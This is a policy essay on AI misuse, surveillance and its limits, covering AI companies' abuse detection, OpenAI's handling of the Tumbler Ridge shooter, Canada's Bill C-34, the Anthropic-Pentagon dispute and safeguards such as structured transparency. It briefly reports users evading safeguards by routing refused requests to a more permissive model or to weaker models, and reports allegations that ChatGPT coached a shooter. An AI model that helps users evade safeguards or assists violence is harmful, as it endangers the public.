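The first was the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. A review group appointed by President Obama had reached a similar conclusion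 a month earlier.

Congress then replaced the programme with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. The board reported in 2020 that this version had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. Only one of those leads resulted in an investigation.

The board took a much more favourable view of Section 702, which let the agencies read the messages of chosen foreigners abroad. In July 2014 the board reported about 30 cases in which this surveillance had alerted the government to previously unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it had helped with an existing investigation. Most of the cases had no connection to the United States. The best-known success came in 2009, when the NSA was watching an email address used by al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Najibullah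 Zazi, who lived in Colorado, wrote to it for advice on making explosives, and the FBI stopped him from bombing the New York subway.

The crucial difference is probably that the phone programme collected records about everybody, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with terrorism, while Section 702 started with people the agencies already had a reason to watch. Suppose the system in the table screened only 10,000 people who had been in contact with known terrorists, and ten of the 10,000 were plotters. With the same accuracy, it would flag about ten plotters and ten innocent people.

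This record doesn't rule out better results from AI. The old phone programme didn't collect conversations, and analysts had far too little time to examine most of the records. The successes of Section 702 are hard to check, because most of the details are secret and come from the agencies themselves. But the NSA noticed Zazi because he needed help from a terrorist it was already watching. A loner who gets that help from an AI model doesn't have to contact such a person, so surveillance that starts from known suspects would miss the attackers AI is supposed to create.

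### What AI companies catch

A lone attacker who uses a hosted model still reveals something, because the company can read the conversation. Novices have to ask the most questions, so AI companies are well placed to notice the people their models would help most. They are less well placed to notice an expert who asks one or two narrow questions.

Anthropic's record on detecting misuse is mixed. The blocked chikungunya request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and warned governments and other AI companies, but the operator had access again within days. The platform's developer also set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a rival company's more permissive model.

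Safeguards also differ between one company's models. Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher off its best models, so the researcher did all of that work on two of its weakest, which had lighter safeguards. The company estimates that those models gave mostly clerical help. The lighter safeguards did little harm in this case, but they would do more if the weakest models in common use became good enough to guide an attack.

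Detection can also be slow. Criminals used one stolen Claude access key for about three weeks, and some members of the same loose group could take over a company's systems in an afternoon. In another case, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the other person believed the profile was real. An investigator had to look at the whole operation to recognise the fraud.

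Open-weight models are the largest gap in monitoring, and the move to them that Anthropic described to Axios has already begun. Once they match hosted models in a particular ability, a company that monitors its users will mostly catch people who are careless or don't know about the alternatives. Many criminals are careless, so monitoring is still useful, but a defence against mass killing can't depend on it.

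For advanced biology, Anthropic wants to stop relying on detection. It would offer the most powerful abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and keep enough records to investigate misuse. If 100,000 biologists applied for access, Bostrom's rate of one in a million would give an expected 0.1 plotters among them, compared with 100 in the whole population. A trusted scientist can still be an attacker, as the FBI concluded about the anthrax letters of 2001. But checking people who want a dangerous tool is a far smaller task than looking for plotters among everybody, and it doesn't require monitoring everyone else.

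Nobody outside these companies can work out how many attackers they catch. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless users it investigated, and it can't count the attackers it never noticed.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A mass shooting in Canada has made it much more urgent to decide when AI companies should report their users to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. DW reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

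Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system found the account and employees then reviewed it, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Republic reports that the company's threshold at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Israel National News reports that some employees wanted to tell the authorities, but company leaders decided against it.

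By Bostrom's three tests, this case should have been easier than most. There were eight months between the ban and the attack, and OpenAI could see the conversations, which were alarming enough for it to close the account. But OpenAI and the police each had only part of the information. According to Israel National News, the police had visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to do more. It might also have only added to the serious warnings they already had, so we can't know whether it would have prevented the attack.

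OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider making a report. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered today. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

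The pressure grew in September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia asked for a change to federal criminal law to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, though it wasn't clear whether he meant an existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). If the reports of coaching are right, a model that refused to help might have done some good even if nobody had called the police.

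### Should companies have to report users?

The existing bill, C-34, would not require AI companies to report dangerous users. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police, and how often they notify them.

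Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes requiring AI companies to report users to the police. Finding dangerous users would mean analysing everyone's private conversations, which Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, considers little different from emails, texts or searches. He recalls that the government dropped a 2021 proposal for rapid reporting by social media companies after critics warned that it would encourage excessive reporting. He would start with a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. In June, Geist (2026) welcomed the government's decision to leave mandatory police reporting out of Bill C-34.

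The same result may follow without a formal duty. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague obligations, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, will push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This is plausible, because the national scandal a company risks by not reporting a killer is worse for it than a complaint from a harmless user it reported. OpenAI loosened its reporting criteria without any law requiring it to.

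The case for reporting is stronger when the consequences for innocent people are mild. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users in Canada, five of whom are planning a killing, and the company reports one user in 10,000 each year. The police would get 1,000 reports a year, or about 20 a week, and at least 995 of them would be about harmless people. A careful visit to each person might still be worthwhile. If the police arrived with guns drawn, or kept every name on a permanent list, the same reports would do much more damage.

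Reporting may also discourage people with violent thoughts from confiding in the chatbot if they know that the company might call the police. C-34's crisis measures work only if people keep talking. A person who intends to kill has the strongest reason to stay quiet or to use an open-weight model. Nobody knows how large these effects would be. A narrow rule that covered only serious threats to other people would probably reduce them, but a vague one would make anyone with dark thoughts unsure what was safe to say.

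MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee studying C-34 had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The minister responsible said he was open to changes, and his party has the majority to decide which ones pass.

### How to measure the catch rate

AI companies could publish what happened after each report to the police. The most useful information would be how many reports led officers to a weapon or a credible plan, how many concerned harmless people, and what the police did to those people. C-34 calls for companies to provide the number and circumstances of their reports but doesn't specifically mention outcomes, and the circumstances would be left out of the published version. The case for a duty to report would be strong if one report in ten uncovered a real plan, but at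 one in 10,000 the police would probably do better to spend the time on other leads.

An independent body could also investigate every mass killing or major hack to find out whether the attacker had used a hosted model, whether the company had noticed, and whether it had told anyone. This would give a rough estimate of how often monitoring catches the attackers who matter most. It would also show what share of them had used open-weight models. If that share rose from one in ten to half over two years, monitoring by AI companies would be becoming less useful, even if they banned many accounts.

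Biology has almost no attacks to study, so researchers could test monitoring by hiding a few hundred simulated plots among ordinary conversations on several companies' models. Biologists would write some of the plots and novices the others, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, and the companies' monitoring teams wouldn't know when the test was running. If the teams caught nearly all the novices but few of the biologists, monitoring hosted models would give reasonable protection against the loners Amodei describes, but governments would need other protection against experts. If the teams missed many of the novices too, surveillance of the wider population would be very unlikely to do better, since it would usually have less evidence than a company that can read every question the attacker asks.

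## Whether monitoring capacity becomes wider power, and what can limit it

The ability to watch everyone gives a government wider power only if it uses what it learns for more than catching attackers. There is good evidence that governments do this, in democracies as well as in China. But they built most of the systems involved for reasons unrelated to AI-equipped attackers, which casts doubt on a different part of the argument.

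### Protests and facial recognition in China

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether Chinese security agencies buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. The researchers used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

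The researchers compared each prefecture (usually a city and the countryside around it) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers looked at unrest that depended partly on the weather. When there were protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether a particular prefecture would have protests too. Purchases also rose after this kind of unrest. The main estimate of this rise was nearly 0.38 standard deviations, but the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24. The effect is probably real but smaller than the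 main estimate.

They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. When agencies had bought cameras as well, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

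Agencies that bought more of the technology hired fewer police officers a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks. This supports Amodei's fear that AI will make rulers less dependent on people who could refuse an order, although these agencies still employed many police.

In the study, more facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest in average weather, so it seems to have dampened surges without making people much quieter in general. The police also chose which areas to buy it for, and other measures they took at the same time might explain part of the result. The data can't show whether the police arrested protesters, frightened them or stopped them from organising. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

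They also found that repression helped the companies improve. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these products were for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of agency.

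*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Their political institutions also tended to deteriorate around the time they bought it. That doesn't prove that the imports caused the deterioration, since a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy the technology.

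### Cases from democracies

A Polish government used surveillance against an opposition campaign. It had bought Pegasus, software that secretly takes over a phone, and the public learned of the purchase only years later. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Krzysztof Brejza's phone had been hacked with Pegasus 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. The governing party denied spying on its opponents and won that election, but it lost power in 2023. The next government reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people over about five years.

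The FBI began tapping Martin Luther King's phones in 1963 on the grounds that one of his advisers had communist ties. It then recorded his private life in hotel rooms, and in 1964 sent him a tape with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. King continued his work, and a Senate committee exposed the operation in 1975.

Neither case involved AI, and an election or an investigation eventually corrected some of the abuse in both. Each also required people to listen to recordings or read messages, which AI can now do with little human effort.

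Monitoring can also change the behaviour of people nobody has threatened. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell abruptly after Snowden's revelations about NSA surveillance, though most of the people who stopped reading them had presumably done nothing wrong.

Facial recognition may also have benefits. A 2024 study of 268 American cities by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that its use was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, without wider racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. Cities that adopt it may differ from others in ways the study did not account for. But if the benefit is real, voters have a good reason to accept such systems, and it would be a mistake to treat every purchase as a step towards tyranny.

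### The Pentagon's demand

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The agencies' terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and even conduct offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

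These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, block a request, or switch off a model it had delivered.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law doesn't address, such as turning the data that agencies buy into a file on every American.

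Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

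Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The contract ties this limit to a list of existing laws and policies. Three days later the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and specified that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. The NSA and the Pentagon's other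 intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the service.

OpenAI's agreement has one clear advantage over Anthropic's old terms. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, so it can look for violations, and its security-cleared staff work with the government. OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract.

How well a contract limits monitoring depends heavily on its exact wording. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports the objection that the Pentagon could change the policies the contract cites. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing. The published extract gives a date for the policy on autonomous weapons, but includes no statement that later changes to surveillance law would have no effect.

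Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* asks what "intentional" and "deliberate" mean for a large dataset that includes Americans incidentally. Suppose an analyst has the model search the movements of ten million phones for a foreign spy, and nine million belong to Americans. The analyst could say the search didn't deliberately track any Americans, even though the model processed all their movements. OpenAI's safeguards might not help, because a model that receives a list of phone locations can't easily tell who owns the phones or how the government got the data.

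### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the government's actions by late March, and she ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, the official who had written its justification emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

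In the Washington case, however, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation. Its order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), still accepted that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported the company with a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

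On 25 September the court upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and excluding it from defence work.

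On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

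### How far a company can restrain a state

Anthropic's refusal turned a contract negotiation into a public argument about domestic surveillance, and probably helped to produce OpenAI's clause on purchased data. Judge Lin's ruling also showed that a court may protect a company that refuses. But the company had to be able to afford the dispute. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and few smaller suppliers would survive a comparable loss.

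The Pentagon had another AI supplier within hours of the refusal. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about 33%. Even if all five did, the government could run an open-weight model some months behind theirs. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd are much harder to replace, because there are thousands of them and they have to be there in person.

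It is also debatable whether companies should have this power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president, and Amodei himself lists AI companies among the actors to fear. A law from Congress would be a better restraint on surveillance because it would bind every supplier and have democratic authority.

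### What makes surveillance grow

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military work, and didn't cite AI-equipped terrorists to justify its demand. Other recent programmes also have purposes that long predate chatbots.

In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose people to deport and track those who leave. A useful test for a monitoring programme like this is whether a government would still want it if AI didn't help attackers.

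| Programme | Main purpose | Would it exist if AI gave attackers no help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese facial recognition, from 2013 | Policing and controlling unrest | Yes |
| Section 702, from 2008 | Foreign intelligence | Yes |
| American purchases of location data | Investigations and intelligence | Yes |
| ICE's ImmigrationOS | Deportation | Yes |
| Mali's Lakana 360 | Tracking people of interest to the state | Almost certainly |
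| Filters for biological weapons on chatbots | Stopping AI-assisted attackers | No |
| Proposed American checks on cloud customers | Stopping foreign hackers from training AI models | Probably not |

So far, AI has contributed to the growth of surveillance mainly by making it cheaper. Companies run the programmes that respond to AI-equipped attackers, and these programmes mostly monitor users of AI and computing services. Anthropic responded to the hacking campaigns it uncovered by banning accounts, and the campaigns did not lead to the installation of surveillance cameras.

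The original argument therefore explains today's surveillance poorly. Governments can now cite attackers with AI as a new justification for surveillance, but those attackers are not the main reason it has grown.

This could change after a major attack. The Patriot Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, greatly expanded surveillance. The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk at about the same time. The hijackers had used knives and airline tickets, so surveillance expanded without fear of a new technology. An AI-assisted attack on that scale might lead to a similar expansion, with much better tools already available. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed far fewer people but still led to demands that AI companies report their users.

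### Structured transparency in practice

If monitoring grows, for whatever reason, it matters whether anyone can confine it to its stated purpose. Structured transparency is the most ambitious technical attempt to do this. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into five questions: who can see the data, what the result reveals, whether the data are genuine, whether the calculation is correct, and who controls the whole process.

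Suppose the police want to find people who have both asked a chatbot for help with a dangerous virus and had a DNA order refused. AI companies have flagged 50,000 people, DNA companies have refused orders from 2,000, and ten people are on both lists. If the companies handed over their lists, the police would receive 51,990 names. A better system could work as follows.

1. An independent inspector checks that each list follows published criteria, so that nobody can slip in the names of protesters.
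2. The companies disguise the names. Each name becomes a number, *x*. The AI companies raise it to a secret power, *a*, and the DNA companies raise the result to their own secret power, *b*. Because (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*, a person on both lists ends up with the same disguised number, and the companies can match the two without showing each other the names. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards to *x*.
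3. The police learn only that there are ten matches.
4. The ten names stay encrypted until a judge, a privacy regulator and an inspector chosen by the opposition have considered the request. Any two of them can release the names.
5. An auditor confirms that the software did what everyone had agreed, and keeps a record of the request.

The police would never see the other 51,980 names. But the system can match people only if the companies know who they are. An attacker could evade it by giving one company a false name, so the companies might need to check everybody's identity more strictly.

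The key to the names can be split so that no official can use it alone. Suppose the key is 42. The designer draws the line *y* = 42 + 5*x* and gives the judge its height at *x* = 1, which is 47. The regulator gets 52 (at *x* = 2) and the inspector gets 57 (at *x* = 3). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key at *x* = 0, but one alone can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

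The number of people who must approve a request matters a great deal. The table assumes that each of them has an independent 10% chance of approving an improper request and a 10% chance of rejecting a proper one.

| Who must agree | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials blocks more improper requests than relying on one official, and it blocks fewer proper ones. Requiring all three to approve blocks nearly every improper request, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the proper ones. In an emergency, a government would have a strong argument for dropping the requirement that all three approve.

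These figures depend on the three people being independent. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which hardly anyone ended up buying. The chip was designed to encrypt phone calls but keep a spare key for investigators, split into two halves. The Treasury would have held one half and a standards agency the other, but both answered to the president.

Apple came closer to the full idea in 2021 with a plan to check people's online photo collections against a list of known images of child abuse. Apple could have decrypted the matching images only after an account had about 30 of them. Each image on the list had to come from child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Critics objected that governments could demand that the list include other images, such as protest posters, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

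Structured transparency mainly stops officials from browsing records to find opponents or blackmail material. Even if the mathematics works perfectly, a determined government could get around it by appointing loyal people to hold the key, widening the criteria for the lists, or ordering companies to send it a second, unprotected copy of the data.

### Warrants for purchased data

A simpler limit would be to require a warrant before an agency buys data that it would need a warrant to demand. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. Five days earlier, a proposal to require a warrant to search for Americans in messages collected under Section 702 had failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden and others introduced in 2023, would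 impose both requirements. Montana restricted data purchases by its own police in 2025, but a state law doesn't bind the FBI.

A warrant requirement makes it much harder to search a whole population for people nobody suspects of a crime. It gives less protection to someone the police already want to investigate, because they can usually find something to tell a judge.

A government agency could get around the law by paying a contractor for a list of "high-risk" people and arguing that it had never bought their location records. The law would therefore need to cover anything a company derives from the data. Emergency exceptions are another weakness, because officials usually decide what counts as an emergency and a judge may not review the decision until later.

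### Audits and deletion

Independent auditors can make it harder for an agency to hide misuse, especially when it is common. If 1% of the FBI's 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025 had broken the rules, a random sample of 300 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the only improper search had targeted the president's main rival, the same sample would have had a 4% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore examine every search for a politician, judge or journalist, as well as a random sample of the rest.

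They also need a complete record of searches. An agency could send each entry to a court immediately, so that nobody could later delete an embarrassing one. This wouldn't reveal a search made on a second system that kept no record.

A government can escape an audit simply by removing the auditors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. He also removed three members of the privacy board that oversees counterterrorism surveillance, which left it with too few members to act as a full board. A judge later ruled that firing the inspectors general was illegal but didn't reinstate them.

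Deletion limits what a government can learn about the past, including secrets it could use to blackmail someone years later. New Hampshire's police have to delete number-plate records within three minutes unless a plate matches one they are looking for. They can still find a stolen car, but they don't build up a history of everyone's journeys. If a system deletes its records after 30 days, a new government inherits about a sixtieth of the records it would get from a system that keeps them for five years.

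Deletion still limits a government after the rule requiring it is repealed, unlike the legal limits on searches. A government that repeals a warrant requirement can immediately search everything it holds. If it repeals a deletion rule, it has to start collecting again, because the deleted records are gone unless a data broker has kept a copy. Agencies would also have to delete the summaries and dossiers that AI wrote from the records, because a dossier can be more useful for blackmail than the data behind it.

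Deletion hampers investigators, who sometimes learn only years later which records mattered. It also doesn't stop live tracking, so a government could still identify who is at a protest while it is happening.

### Letting people watch the watchers

The writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras were going to spread anyway, so the public should be able to watch the authorities in return. Estonia has adopted a modest version of this. For many official records, people there can check online which public bodies have looked at their data, and ask why. An official who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity, or looked up a judge for political reasons, would risk being found out by that person.

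This gives some power to the people being watched, but it works badly for secret investigations. Telling suspected terrorists that the police had opened their files would alert them to the investigation, so governments exempt such searches, and an abusive government would claim the same exemption for its political searches. Requiring agencies to notify people within two years, unless a judge agreed to an extension, would help because most innocent people would eventually learn that they had been searched.

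Citizens can also collect information about officials, but they often need a company's help to share it. ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Apple removed it from its store in October 2025 at the Justice Department's request. The government said the app put officers in danger, while its developer compared it to apps that warn drivers about speed traps. Users could still film officers in the street, but they had lost an easy way to warn one another, while ICE still had its own software for tracking people.

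### Better evidence

Researchers could test what drives surveillance by applying the method of Beraja and colleagues to 20 or 30 countries, including democracies. They would compare the dates of surveillance contracts with those of protests, elections, AI-assisted attacks and price cuts. If attacks are the main cause, purchases should jump after them, even in countries with little unrest. If low cost is the main cause, purchases should rise steadily as prices fall, with or without attacks.

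Changes of government offer the best chance to learn how often monitoring serves political ends, because the new leaders have a motive to open the old files. A review of Poland's 578 cases could show what share of the targets were politicians, lawyers or journalists, and whether a court knew who they were when it approved the surveillance. An independent commission should do this review, since a new government also has a motive to exaggerate. The fourth premise would look much weaker if only 1% of targets in several countries were political, but it would be hard to deny if 20% were.

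Governments could test structured transparency before relying on it. A trial might use invented records and give a hostile team the powers of a minister, such as appointing officials, issuing secret orders and declaring an emergency. The system would offer little protection against a bad government if the team could get the names in the records within a week without anyone outside noticing. If the team needed months and had to change the law in public, courts, journalists and voters would at least have a chance to respond.
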